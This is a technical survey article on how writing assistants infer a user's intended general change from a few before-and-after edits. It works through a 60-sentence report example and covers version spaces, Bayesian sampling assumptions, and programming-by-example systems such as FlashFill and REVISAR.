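# How assistants should generalize a user's few edits into broader changes

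## What must an assistant work out from a few edits?

Some writing assistants can generalize from a user's corrections. The user fixes a few passages, and the assistant, today usually a program built on a large language model, guesses what general change the user had in mind and applies it to the rest of the document or to drafts it writes later. Here, an edit is a change the user makes to a text, which the assistant sees as a before-and-after pair. The inferred rule is the assistant's guess at the general change behind the edits. Research on this problem comes from language processing, programming tools and the psychology of teaching, and most studies measure only one part of it.

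A single example will serve throughout. A user has a 60-sentence report and changes two sentences of it:

- "The survey was conducted by the field team in order to measure demand" becomes "The field team ran the survey to measure demand".
- "The results were reviewed by the board prior to approval" becomes "The board reviewed the results before approval".

The user then leaves the other 58 sentences to the assistant.

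| Kind of sentence | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passive, names who acted | 12 | "The pilot was, after two delays, approved by the regional office" |
| Passive, does not name who acted | 6 | "The samples were contaminated" |
| Active, with a wordy phrase | 9 | "The team met in order to plan the launch" |
| Quotation from a contract, passive and wordy | 2 | "Payment shall be made by the client prior to delivery" |
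| Fine already | 29 | "The team was finished by noon" |

The assistant has to infer a rule from the two edits. Both make a passive sentence active and shorten a wordy phrase, and the first also replaces "conducted" with the plainer "ran". The user might care about one of these changes or all of them. Suppose the user wants the active voice wherever a sentence names who acted, the wordy phrases gone, and quotations left exactly as they are. Then the assistant should change 21 sentences and leave 37 alone.

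### Four tasks, and how each goes wrong

The assistant has to infer a rule from the edits, determine its scope (the places, documents and occasions the user means it to cover), find the places within that scope, and rewrite each one without changing anything else.

If the assistant reads the two edits only as "use the active voice", it will pass over "The team met in order to plan the launch" and the eight sentences like it. These are missed places, passages the user would have wanted changed. A more careful search would not have found them, because the rule doesn't cover them.

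An assistant can infer the right rule and still overgeneralize by applying it outside the scope the user intended. For example, it might change a quotation from the contract, "Payment shall be made by the client prior to delivery", to "The client shall pay before delivery". The new sentence is better prose, but it misquotes the contract. The assistant can't learn this limit from the two edits because neither touched a quotation. It has to know already that people don't restyle other people's words inside quotation marks.

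Finding the places to edit is nearly mechanical in the report, though simple searches make mistakes. A search for "was" followed directly by a verb misses the sentence about the pilot, and a looser search for "was" and "by" also matches "The team was finished by noon", where noon is not an actor. *LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes harder cases from long documents. Someone who renames "Microsoft" to "MS" in one section also has to find "MSFT". Someone who changes one paragraph from passive to active voice may leave distant sections inconsistent with the new style, even though no cross-reference connects them.

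The next step is to rewrite the sentences. "The samples were contaminated" doesn't name an actor, so an assistant that insists on the active voice must invent one. The rule-based converter in *Generating Animations from Screenplays* (2019) inserts "Somebody" as the subject, which may be fine for an animation but suggests sabotage in a report. A fluent language model can do worse and write "The lab contaminated the samples". This is meaning drift, a change in what the text says that the user did not ask for. *Sentence Object Notation* (2018), a scheme for encoding sentences independently of any one language, instead requires the text generator to use the passive when a sentence has no agent, as in "An apple was eaten". The assistant should likewise keep the passive in the report's six sentences that have no actor.

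A milder rewriting failure is over-editing, which means changing more of a passage than the intended change requires. For example, rewriting the sentence about the launch as "The group gathered to plan the rollout" removes "in order to" but also replaces three other words.

Success at one task is weak evidence of success at the next. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?*, separated finding the places to edit from rewriting them by giving a small model the correct locations. Their code-editing tasks came with written instructions, so the experiment didn't test inferring a rule from edits. On 142 tasks that needed changes in several places, the model produced working code 25.4% of the time when given the locations, compared with 11.3% for the best editor that had to find them itself.

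*Scaling Expert Feedback with Reflective Edit Propagation in Compositional Knowledge Bases* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RAID, a system that spreads an engineer's correction of one entry through a technical dictionary. It works in separate steps, first inferring what the engineer meant, then planning a search for the affected entries, then drafting new descriptions and waiting for approval. The engineer can therefore object to the inferred intent before any entry has changed.

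### This document or the next one

Propagation means applying an inferred rule to places the user has not edited. In the report, the only candidates are 58 sentences, and a patient reader can check every one.

An assistant learning for future drafts starts from the same edits but has no such list. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao et al., 2024) treats edits as evidence of hidden preferences and uses those preferences to generate later responses. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) describes the aim as saving editing effort, because some people have to correct a generic draft more than others do.

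Scope is much harder to judge when the assistant applies a preference to future documents. A user who wants active sentences in this report may want them in every report, or only in reports for this board, and may not want them at all in a methods section for a journal that expects the passive. Errors are also harder to see. The assistant can list a wrongly changed sentence in this report beside its original, but a future draft written to the wrong preference has no original, so the user may only notice that it seems a bit off.

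### Edits compared with instructions

The user could have spared the assistant most of the guessing by typing "make passives active where the actor is named, cut wordy phrases, leave quotations alone". In *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) studied the same choice between showing and telling by having teachers help a learner collect valuable objects in a simple game. A learner who watches the teacher pick up a pink circle can't tell whether the color, the shape or the combination matters. The researchers argue that language gives a teacher more control over the scope of the lesson.

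*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared verbal teaching with demonstration in a later pair of experiments. Participants played ten rounds of a similar game in pairs, with the teacher either sending chat messages or replaying the level. Words conveyed complicated rules better than demonstrations did, and learners who only saw demonstrations tended to settle on a rule simpler than the true one. In the second experiment, some teachers could see which objects were valuable but not their colours or shapes. Their verbal teaching got much worse, while their demonstrations stayed effective. So an instruction depends on the user having the right terms. Many people can fix a passive sentence but can't say what was wrong with it, and their edits may convey what they want better than an instruction would.

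A user doesn't choose their edits to teach the assistant a rule. In *Showing versus Doing* (2026, first appeared in 2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues asked some participants to reach a goal on a grid and others to show a partner where the goal was. For two of the three possible goals, the direction of the final step could help to rule out the alternatives. People who were showing chose the informative approach in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, against 1.05 for people just doing the task. The researchers also point out that 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 are equally valid examples of even numbers, but a learner who sees the first set will probably conclude that the rule is "the number 2".

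A user working on a report fixes the sentences that bother them, rather than choosing edits to teach the assistant. Both edits in the example happen to change sentences that were passive and wordy. Much like the examples 2, 2, 2, they don't show whether the user objected to the passive voice, the wordiness or both.

Assistants sometimes do better with an example than with a written description. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested software agents on 280 formatting tasks in real Word documents, each phrased in three ways. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, got every required setting right in 62.9% of tasks when the instruction listed the changes, 77.1% when it pointed to another object to match, and 40.7% when the agent had to work out from the document what formatting was missing. In that last condition, about one output in ten altered something other than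 the target.

Not every system did better with pointing (Codex with GPT-5.5 did better with the list), and Ding and colleagues suggest that copying settings by program can be easier than translating a description into settings. Prose style has no settings to copy, so the 77.1% probably doesn't carry over to the report. The fall to 40.7% seems more relevant, though it includes both failures to infer the change and failures to carry it out, and each task involved only one object.

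### Which edits generalize

The assistant must first work out whether an edit follows a general rule at all. If the user changes "40 sites" to "42 sites", the edit corrects a fact and matters only where the report repeats the number. Moving the summary to the front is a one-time change to the structure. Fixing "teh" suggests only that the assistant should check for other typos. A change of style is the kind of edit most likely to apply to sentences that share no content with the one the user changed.

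Researchers call the goal behind an edit its intention. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026) surveys about two dozen schemes for labelling intentions. A common one first separates surface edits (fluency, formatting) from edits that change meaning (adding information, correcting or sourcing a fact, simplifying). The report's edits fit this scheme badly. An edit that puts a sentence into the active voice and trims "in order to" falls into both categories, because the first change looks like fluency and the second looks like simplification. The whole edit would probably count as rephrasing under the annotation guide in *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (2022), which defines rephrasing as rewriting that adds no new information.

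*NewsEdits 2.0* (2024) makes a more useful distinction for deciding which edits to generalize. It separates edits that enforce a formal style guide from grammar corrections and from edits that only reflect a preference. A style-guide edit by definition applies a written rule, while a preferential edit might express a lasting taste or a passing one.

No label is enough on its own to decide whether an edit should spread. In RAID, corrections of meaning should spread, so if an engineer redefines a symbol, every entry containing that symbol needs an update. Changes of capitalization and expanded abbreviations should stay local by default. This is roughly the reverse of the report, where the user wants surface style carried through. Even within RAID the default was contestable, since Guo and colleagues found that some experts wanted the option of spreading surface fixes too.

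An assistant that treated every edit as a hint about style would have misread most of the edits in *Re3* (Ruan, Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2024). Annotators labeled 11,648 sentence-level edits in 314 revised scientific papers. Changes to facts or evidence made up 45.0% and changes to claims 15.4%, against 21.8% for clarity and 14.4% for grammar. These papers were under peer review, and the count includes sentences that authors added or deleted outright, so the proportions would surely differ for a business report.

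People also find it hard to tell the intention behind an edit. On a first trial set, annotators' agreement was only 0.40, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It reached 0.78 after further training and discussion. Some edits can't be understood without the whole document. If an author renames a method, the change looks like a switch to a different method until the reader sees that the method was renamed consistently elsewhere, which shows that the edit was for clarity.

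Edits that follow a general pattern rarely repeat word for word. *Automatic Correction of Human Translations* (2022) found that in two of its three collections, only about 20% of the edits in the test material also appeared exactly in the training material. Capitalizing product names, for instance, produces a different edit for every product. The same replacement can also be right in one sentence and wrong in another. The size of an edit matters too. *Learning to Represent Edits* (2018), an early attempt to have neural networks transfer an edit from one context to another, covered changes like "add definite articles" but not ones like "rewrite act 2, scene 3".

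### Scoring the result

Precision is the share of the assistant's changes that the user wanted. Recall is the share of the wanted changes that the assistant made. *CoEdPilot* (2024), a paper on a tool that recommends code edits, expresses both as fractions. If the tool flags *g* files, *h* of them correctly, and *m* files needed a change, precision is *h/g* and recall is *h/m*. With 21 wanted changes in the report, three assistants would score as follows.

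| What the assistant changes | Changes made | Wanted | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passives that name who acted | 12 | 12 | 100% | 57% |
| Every passive, contract included | 20 | 12 | 60% | 57% |
| Every passive and every wordy sentence | 29 | 21 | 72% | 100% |

Many papers combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 84% for the last row. All these scores depend on what the user meant. If the user had cared only about the active voice, they would have wanted just 12 of the 29 changes, and precision would drop to 41%.

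Precision and recall, counted this way, measure whether the assistant picked the right sentences. An assistant that picks the right 21 and garbles every one still has perfect precision and recall. To measure how much a rewrite changed, researchers often use edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Counting in words, shortening "in order to" to "to" in the sentence about the launch takes two deletions. The version with "group", "gathered" and "rollout" takes five edits, and the extra three are over-editing.

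Edit distance can't detect meaning drift because, as Lan and colleagues point out, string comparison works only on the surface of the text. The user's edit to the sentence about the board has a distance of six words and keeps the meaning. Changing "before" to "after" in the edited sentence has a distance of only one word, but it means the board reviews the results after the approval has gone through.

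## Why do a few edits fit so many different rules?

The user's two edits exclude very little. All four of these rules fit them:

| Rule | What the assistant would change | Further changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Passives that name who acted, and wordy phrases, but not in quotations | 21 |
| B | All passives and wordy phrases, including quotations and passives with no actor | 29 |
| C | The same as A, but only in the opening section | 3 |
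| D | Every sentence, by making it shorter | 58 |

The user wants A. The edits also fit D, though it may look far-fetched. The first edit cut its sentence from 13 words to nine, and the second from ten to seven.

The version space is the set of all candidate rules that agree with the examples seen so far. Lau, Wolfman and colleagues (2001) applied this idea to text editing in *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra*. Their system, SMARTedit, records a user doing the first round or two of a repetitive job, such as numbering a shopping list, and builds a program to finish it. If the user moves the cursor from the start of line 5 to the start of line 6, they may have meant "move to the next line" or "move to the beginning of line 6". Both programs stay in the version space because they fit the example, while "move to line 7" is ruled out. The two remaining programs give different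 results when the user starts from any other line.

A new example can only shrink the version space, but the space may start out enormous. *SynGuar* (2021) presents a method for calculating how many input-output examples are enough when a computer builds a program from them. In the paper's running example, up to 10⁴² programs could still fit after the first example, and it took 149 examples to guarantee, with high probability, a program close to the right one. *Programming Not Only by Example* (2017) reports smaller numbers for a set of programming exercises, but hundreds or thousands of programs of the right length still matched the starting examples. Users won't supply nearly enough examples to rule out the wrong programs. In the study by Lau and colleagues, users didn't want to demonstrate a task more than once or twice.

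Rules about prose have no formal grammar, so nobody can count the possible ones in the same way, but it's easy to add to the four above. The user might want shorter sentences only where the original sentence has more than nine words, or plain English only in sentences about what staff did.

Rules with different scopes can still give the same result on a particular sentence. SMARTedit uses this by running every surviving program on the next piece of text and collecting the different results. In the report, all four rules would change the three remaining flawed sentences in the opening section, but only rule D would also change the 29 sentences that are already fine.

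### How the user chose the edits

To compare rules that all fit, the assistant needs to know how plausible each was beforehand (its prior probability) and how likely the user would have been to make these particular edits if that rule were the right one (its likelihood). Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(rule | edits) = P(edits | rule) × P(rule) ÷ the sum of the same product over all the rules

Suppose the priors are 0.4 for A, 0.1 for B, 0.3 for C and 0.2 for D. These numbers are invented, but it is reasonable to give A a higher prior than B, since few people want an assistant to rewrite a contract they are quoting.

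The likelihoods depend on how the user came to edit these two sentences rather than others. A simple assumption is that the user picked them at random from all the sentences they wanted to change. Counting the two already edited, A covers 23 sentences, so the chance of picking any particular one is 1/23, and the chance of picking this pair in this order is 1/23², or 1/529. (This allows the same sentence to be picked twice, which keeps the arithmetic simple.) C covers only five sentences, so under C the chance is 1/5², or 1/25, about 21 times as high.

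| Rule | Sentences covered | Prior | After one random pick | After two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 23 | 40% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| B | 31 | 10% | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| C | 5 | 30% | 71.5% | 92.9% |
| D | 60 | 20% | 4.0% | 0.4% |

The assistant would now be about 93% sure of C, which is wrong, although its reasoning is sound. If the user had wanted changes throughout the report and picked two sentences at random, it's unlikely that both would be in the opening section.

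Suppose instead that the two edited sentences are the first two in the report, and that the user began at the top. Whether the user wanted A, B, C or D, they would have edited those two sentences first. The edits are equally likely under every rule, so they provide no evidence about scope and the priors don't change.

The choice between these two stories greatly affects the probability that the user wants a particular sentence changed, which is the total probability of the rules that would change it.

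| Sentences | Rules that would change them | If picked at random | If begun at the top |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 flawed ones left in the opening section | A, B, C, D | 100% | 100% |
| 18 similar ones in later sections | A, B, D | 7% | 70% |
| 8 passives without an actor or in contract quotations | B, D | 1% | 30% |
| 29 that are fine already | D | 0.4% | 20% |

Although the edits and priors are the same in both cases, an assistant that changed every sentence whose probability is above one half would make three changes in the first case and 21 in the second.

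The random-picking story always favors the narrowest rule that fits the edits. The narrowest of all is "change these two sentences and nothing else", which would rank above even C. The assistant can rule it out only because the user has asked it to deal with the rest of the report.

Real users probably fall somewhere between the two stories. In *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization* (2012), Navarro, Dry and Lee describe someone learning how strong beer is, who first tries two Victoria Bitters, a Tooheys New and a Coopers Pale Ale, all at 4.5% or 4.6% alcohol. If these were four independent draws from the world's beers, they would be strong evidence that all beer is between 4% and 5%. But they are all Australian beers that similar bars tend to serve, so they may be worth only one or two independent observations, and the drinker shouldn't be too surprised by a Belgian beer at 8.5%.

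The researchers turn this into a formula with a number θ between 0 and 1, the probability that an example really is a random draw from what the rule covers. Otherwise the example carries no information about scope. For a report of 60 sentences and a rule that covers *n* of them, the likelihood of an edit to any covered sentence is

(1 − θ)/60 + θ/*n*

With θ at 1 this gives the 93% for C, and with θ at 0 it leaves C at its prior of 30%. The probability of C is still 88% at θ = 0.5 and 61% at θ = 0.1, because C covers so few sentences that even a slight belief in random picking puts it ahead. An assistant that sees two neighboring edits at the top of a document should therefore set θ very close to zero, since people usually read from the top. Edits in sentences 4 and 51 would be much better evidence, and would exclude C.

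Navarro and colleagues also tested what people assume, in two experiments with simple one-dimensional problems. Most participants generalized as if they believed a mixture of the two stories. The mixture varied a lot from person to person and also shifted with the pattern of the examples, so an assistant can't copy a single human default.

The assistant could go further and assume that the user chose the edits to teach it. A good teacher who wanted A throughout the report would pick examples from several sections and perhaps point out a quotation to leave alone. The assistant could then treat the lack of such examples as a deliberate hint that C is right.

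In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compared a "literal" robot, which assumes that a person is just doing a task, with a "pedagogic" one, which assumes that the person is teaching, to see which does worse when its assumption is wrong. Suppose that walking on the grass is allowed, but the robot doesn't know this. Someone who is just going somewhere may well take the pavement anyway, whereas a teacher would cross the grass to show that it's allowed. If the robot sees a person on the pavement and wrongly assumes they are teaching, it will become far too confident that the grass is off limits.

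When a person and a robot share the same goal, wrongly assuming the person is teaching never does better than wrongly taking a teacher literally. The proof first compares people working with a robot that takes them literally. By the definition of teaching, a person who teaches this robot does at least as well as one who doesn't try to. The proof then considers a person who isn't teaching. The literal robot already suits that person, so switching to a robot that assumes it is being taught can't help.

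Milli and Dragan then tried both robots on data from 60 people in a grid game, collected earlier by Ho and colleagues. The literal robot did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Someone fixing their own report usually isn't teaching anyone, so the literal assumption looks like the safer default here too, although editing a report is very different from moving around a grid.

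### What untouched text shows

The user has left 58 sentences unchanged. If that meant the user approved of all 58, all four rules would be wrong, since even C calls for three more changes. But the user might have read the sentences without caring much either way, got tired, or not read that far.

How much the assistant can learn from an untouched sentence depends mostly on whether the user read it. For example, B and D would change "The samples were contaminated", while A and C would leave it alone. Suppose that a user who reads a sentence they want changed will fix it 80% of the time. If the assistant knows that the user read this sentence and left it untouched, the combined probability of B and D falls from 30% to 8%. If there is only a 10% chance that the user read it, the probability falls only to 28%. An edit further down the page therefore also makes the untouched sentences above it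 more informative, because it suggests that the user read them.

Learning methods often don't distinguish a draft the user liked from one the user never read. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train language models on logs of drafts and the edits users made to them. One of its signals is the edit distance between the draft and the user's version, so a draft left unchanged gets the best possible score, zero, whether the user was delighted with it or never read it.

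Misra and colleagues recognize that users may improve a draft only partly. A model that learns to imitate a partly improved draft will also learn the faults the user left in. A second method in the paper assumes only that the user prefers the edited version to the original. That assumption is much safer for the report, which is better than it was but still has 21 sentences the user wants changed. The researchers tested their methods on simulated users, though, so the results can't show how often real people leave text as it is when they would rather change it.

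In the main study of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 UK adults each gave their opinions on three political propositions. For each proposition, they wrote a paragraph of their own, and a language model wrote another from their agreement rating, their bullet points or their full paragraph. The researchers then asked them to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

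The writers edited only 23% of the paragraphs, and most of those edits were minor. The researchers had expected more and larger edits. They had planned to analyze how much people edited, but switched to analyzing whether people edited at all.

Much of this silence seems to have been approval. In 63% of cases the writers preferred the model's paragraph to their own, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. But other readers, who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI, thought the AI-assisted ones made the writers seem more extreme, by an average of 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. Most writers said they didn't want that, and the average acceptability rating across writers was 35 out of 100.

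In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some saw a warning before editing, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain why writers accept these distortions. That seems a bit too strong, because a general warning doesn't show writers which sentence in their paragraph overstates their view. Whatever the reason, an assistant that treated every unedited paragraph as fully approved would have learned to make people sound more extreme than they wanted.

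The stakes were low in these studies, and people might edit more carefully when their name is on a report to the board. But the researchers asked the writers to keep editing until the text was right. The user with the report has fixed two sentences and handed over the rest, so an assistant has even less reason to treat the other 58 as approved.

### One edit changes several things at once

Apart from the question of scope, the assistant can't tell from the edit about the survey alone which changes the user cared about, because the voice, length and wording all changed together.

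*Choose, Don't Label* (2026) gives an example from photo editing. A user blurs every face in a picture except that of a smiling woman with blonde hair. A program that blurs everyone who isn't smiling would produce the same picture, and so would one that blurs everyone who isn't blonde.

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes the same difficulty in learning people's preferences from their choices. A common statistical model gives each feature of an option a weight, adds up the weights, and predicts that people will tend to choose the option with the higher total. Such a model could explain the survey edit in the report by giving all the weight to the active voice, all of it to brevity, or a third each to voice, brevity and plain words. The total is the same each time, so the edit isn't evidence for one explanation over another.

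People use background knowledge to narrow down the possible explanations. If a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, most people would guess that the student likes small classes, not names that come early in the alphabet. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that language models can also give sensible reasons for a choice when asked to explain it in words. But background knowledge can only exclude silly explanations. Disliking the passive and disliking wordiness are both sensible, so background knowledge isn't enough to tell which one explains an edit.

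Another approach is to split each revision into "atomic edits", which Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) define in *Actionable Feedback* as the smallest changes that come from a single intention. They used a language model to split doctors' edits to AI-drafted clinical notes in this way. This helps when a doctor corrects a dose and also changes a paragraph into bullet points. It helps less with the report, because the assistant has to guess the user's intention before it can do the splitting. The three changes to the sentence about the survey are one atomic edit if the user wanted plain English, but three if the user had a separate reason for each.

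Sometimes the reason for an edit isn't in the text. Jeong and colleagues estimate from 30,000 patient visits that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's inputs didn't support. For example, a doctor might add a recent lab result that the model never had. When the researchers trained models on simulated edits of this kind without filtering them, the models put more unsupported content into their notes.

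Robotics researchers have dealt for years with corrections that change several things at once. A person who pushes a robot arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's posture and the length of its path. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) handles this by assuming that each correction is about only one feature. The robot estimates which feature the person most likely meant to change and updates only its preference about that feature. This protects against learning from accidental changes, but it would fail on the report, where the user objected to both the passive voice and the wordiness of the same sentence.

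A contrasting example is more reliable because it changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a method in which people move the objects on a table while the robot repeats the same motion. In one test, the robot was supposed to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it. None of the models learned from corrections to the arm that the laptop was the object to avoid. When the corrections moved the laptop instead, one model learned roughly the right area to avoid, but the others still didn't. The researchers generated all the corrections themselves, so nobody yet knows whether ordinary users would think to make them.

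The report's sentence "The team met in order to plan the launch" could serve as a contrasting example because it is already active. If the user cuts "in order", they object to the wordy phrase even without a passive. It is harder to tell whether a user cares about voice or length, because making an English sentence active usually removes "was" and "by", which shortens it. The best evidence against D would be a long, clear, active sentence that the user has obviously read and left alone.

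Well-chosen examples quickly narrow the version space, the set of rules that fit all the examples so far. *Programming Not Only by Example* found this when one of its own authors, an expert, picked the examples. Ordinary users don't know which rules the assistant is still considering, so they can't be expected to pick examples that distinguish between those rules. The assistant has this information, so it can test the rules by proposing a change and seeing whether the user accepts it.

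Suppose the assistant starts from the original priors and offers to change one of the contract quotations, and the user says no. That rules out B and D, and raises A from 40% to 57% and C from 30% to 43%. The rejection also counts against changing other sentences. The chance that the user wants the 18 flawed sentences in later sections changed falls from 70% to 57%, and the chance that they want the 29 that are already fine changed falls from 20% to zero. Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues (2015) note in *How do people learn from negative evidence?* that a negative example usually makes people generalize less, but they also studied exceptions that depend on how people think the examples came about.

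A rejection can be ambiguous too. The user may be fine with changing the sentence but dislike the new wording, in which case B and D are still possible. An acceptance at least shows that the sentence was within scope. If the user accepts a change to a passive sentence in a later section, that rules out C. Even an assistant that had wrongly assumed random picking, and was 93% sure of C, would then give A a probability of 83%.

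## How do programming-by-example systems pick one rule?

Programming by example means building a program from examples of its inputs and desired outputs. The best-known system is FlashFill, which Microsoft released in Excel 2013. A user types one or two results next to a column of data, and FlashFill infers a program and fills in the rest.

FlashFill's task is easier than that of the assistant editing the report, because the column already marks every place to change. FlashFill only has to infer the rule and produce the new text.

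### A small language and a large set of programs

*Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes the method, which starts by restricting what a program can do. A FlashFill program joins pieces of text, and each piece is either fixed text or a stretch copied from the input. The program locates a stretch by counting characters or by the kinds of characters around it, such as "up to the first comma". It can also repeat a step or handle inputs differently depending on their format. Gulwani chose these operations after studying what people asked for on Excel help forums, and left out others that would have made the search too slow.

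Suppose the user types "J. Smith" next to "Smith, Jane". Here are two of the many programs that fit:

- Program 1 joins the second capital letter, a period and a space, and the first word.
- Program 2 joins the capital letter after the comma, a period and a space, and everything before the comma.

| Input | Program 1 | Program 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smith, Jane | J. Smith | J. Smith |
| de la Cruz, Ana Maria | A. de | A. de la Cruz |
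| MacDonald, Ruth | D. MacDonald | R. MacDonald |

The user would probably notice "A. de". "D. MacDonald" is worse, because it looks like a perfectly good name.

FlashFill keeps all the fitting programs without listing them individually. "J. Smith" has eight characters, so there are 128 ways to cut it into pieces. FlashFill draws a graph with nine points, one at each end of the text and one between each pair of neighboring characters, and links each point to every later one, making 36 links. Each link stands for one possible piece, such as "Smith", and stores every expression that could produce it. Any route from the first point to the last, with one expression chosen from each link, is a program, so the 36 links cover all 128 ways of cutting the text. For an output of 100 characters, 5,050 links cover more than 10²⁹ ways.

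FlashFill uses the same method within a piece. If there are ten ways to describe where "Smith" starts and ten ways to describe where it ends, it stores 20 descriptions instead of 100 combinations. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (Le, Raza and colleagues, 2017) reports that such structures can hold up to 10⁵⁰ programs.

This set is the version space, and a second example shrinks it. FlashFill builds a graph for the new example and keeps only what the two graphs have in common. If the user corrects the second row to "A. de la Cruz", program 1 no longer fits. But a program that joins "the second capital letter" to "everything before the comma" still fits both examples, because the A in "Ana" happens to be the second capital letter in its row. That program still produces "D. MacDonald", so the user needs a third example to rule it out.

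When no single chain of pieces fits all the examples, FlashFill sorts the examples into as few groups as it can and looks for a condition that separates them, such as whether the input contains a comma. This also helps it catch users' mistakes. In one case, a user misspelled "Kimberly" in one of three outputs. FlashFill found no condition that set that row apart, so it flagged the row as a likely mistake instead of learning a rule from it.

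### Ranking the programs that fit

FlashFill can put only one answer in a cell, so it ranks the programs that fit the user's examples by simplicity. Gulwani wrote the ranking rules by hand. They rank programs with fewer pieces above those with more, and copying from the input above inserting fixed text. Without the second rule, FlashFill might treat the "J" in "J. Smith" as fixed text and give everyone in the column the initial J. The rules also rank short patterns above long ones, and locating text by the characters around it above counting from the start.

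These preferences are sensible but don't reliably pick program 2. "The second capital letter" is a shorter pattern than "the capital letter after a comma and a space", so the ranking favors it for finding the initial, even though it fails on MacDonald. Gulwani concedes that some of the choices are subjective and justifies them by how well they worked.

They did work well on his tests, which covered more than 100 tasks from help forums and Microsoft's Excel team. Users typically needed only one round if they gave an example of each format in their data, and no task took more than four rounds. The failures were tasks the language couldn't express, mostly ones that needed knowledge of the world, such as turning a date into a day of the week.

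One of the prototype's successes is a little worrying because it depended on a coincidence. A colleague of Gulwani's wanted to count visits only to web addresses in a "pictures" folder. The prototype couldn't test for the word "pictures", but it filled in the column correctly by testing for exactly six slashes, which all the picture addresses and no others contained. One more subfolder in an address would have broken the rule.

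Le and colleagues, several of whom worked on these systems at Microsoft, write that ranking is "not a complete solution". A user can check every result in a short column, but that becomes impractical in a large spreadsheet. They quote John Walkenbach, who wrote well-known books on Excel, warning that the feature can "lead to lots of bad data" because many users will check a few cells and assume the rest are right.

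### Keeping what two edits share

An assistant that edits a document or program also has to work out where a change applies. It can learn one pattern for the original text and another for the edited text, then search for the first pattern to find other places where the change might apply.

Rolim, Soares and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Quick Fixes from Code Repositories*, do this with a tool called REVISAR, which looks for common edits in the histories of Java projects. It relies on anti-unification, a technique that keeps whatever two examples share and turns the differences into blanks. These are two of the edits it found:

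| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First edit | `args[i].equals("--launchdiag")` | `"--launchdiag".equals(args[i])` |
| Second edit | `args[i].equals("--noclasspath")` | `"--noclasspath".equals(args[i])` |
| Pattern | `args[i].equals(?1)` | `?1.equals(args[i])` |

Both lines check whether `args[i]` matches a fixed string, but the original crashes if `args[i]` is null and the swapped version doesn't.

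REVISAR first compares the two "before" versions. They share `args[i]` and `equals` and differ only in the text in quotation marks, so it replaces that text with a blank. It does the same with the two "after" versions, which gives a second pattern with its own blank. It then checks whether the blanks match. Both stand for "--launchdiag" in one edit and "--noclasspath" in the other, so REVISAR treats them as the same blank. If the "after" version of the second edit had contained "-main" instead of "--noclasspath", the blanks wouldn't have matched, and REVISAR would not have found a rule that covers both edits.

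The result is the narrowest pattern that fits both edits, because it has blanks only where the edits differ. Any other pattern that fits must put a blank over something the edits share, so it matches everything the narrow pattern matches and possibly more. For example, `?1.equals(?2)` also fits, but it matches comparisons that don't involve `args[i]`. If a third edit swaps the two sides of `x.equals("abc")`, then `args[i]` is no longer common to all the edits, and the pattern widens automatically. Rolim and colleagues prove that REVISAR finds a rule of this form whenever one exists.

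REVISAR found 89 useful patterns that each appeared in at least three of nine large projects. The researchers asked 164 programmers about nine of the patterns, and they significantly preferred the edited code for eight. The survey is evidence that the patterns were worth having, but it doesn't measure how often applying one to new code would be a mistake.

Anti-unification fails on the report. The user's first edit changed "was conducted by the field team" to "the field team ran", and the second changed "were reviewed by the board" to "the board reviewed". The word "ran" isn't in the second edit, so the rule must have a blank in its place. But "ran" isn't in the user's original first sentence either, so nothing in the "before" pattern can fill that blank. No rule of this form fits both edits, although a reader can see that both change passive voice to active.

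### Edits nobody labeled as examples

FlashFill's users deliberately give it examples. Older tools for repetitive editing often required people to switch into a special mode to give examples, and few did. *On the Fly Synthesis of Edit Suggestions* (Miltner, Gulwani and colleagues, 2019) presents Blue-Pencil, which runs in the background while someone works, without a special mode. It looks for edits that seem to repeat and passes them to a programming-by-example engine. If the engine finds a program that fits them, Blue-Pencil suggests further edits.

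A follow-up paper, *Semi Supervised Program Synthesis for Edit Suggestion* (2020), describes the target as edits that share a structure but may contain different expressions, as in the REVISAR example. Blue-Pencil also has to work out which edits belong together, because nobody labels them and a programmer may fix a typo or abandon an idea between two instances of the same change.

On 37 recorded code-editing sessions, Blue-Pencil's suggestions had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 1.0, so about one suggestion in nine was wrong. These figures cover both inferring the rule and finding where to apply it. Blue-Pencil also works on spreadsheets and simple formatted documents, but this test used only code, where structure is much easier to detect than in prose. Microsoft later built Blue-Pencil into Visual Studio, its programming environment.

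Some edits follow from one another without being alike. The main example in *Overwatch* (Zhang, Bajpai and colleagues, 2022) is a programmer who adds a property called `Id` to a class, so that every object of that class holds a new piece of information. The programmer then adds an input called `id` to the code that creates these objects, and finally a line that stores the input in the property. Overwatch learns such sequences from recordings of programmers at work, by anti-unifying whole series of edits.

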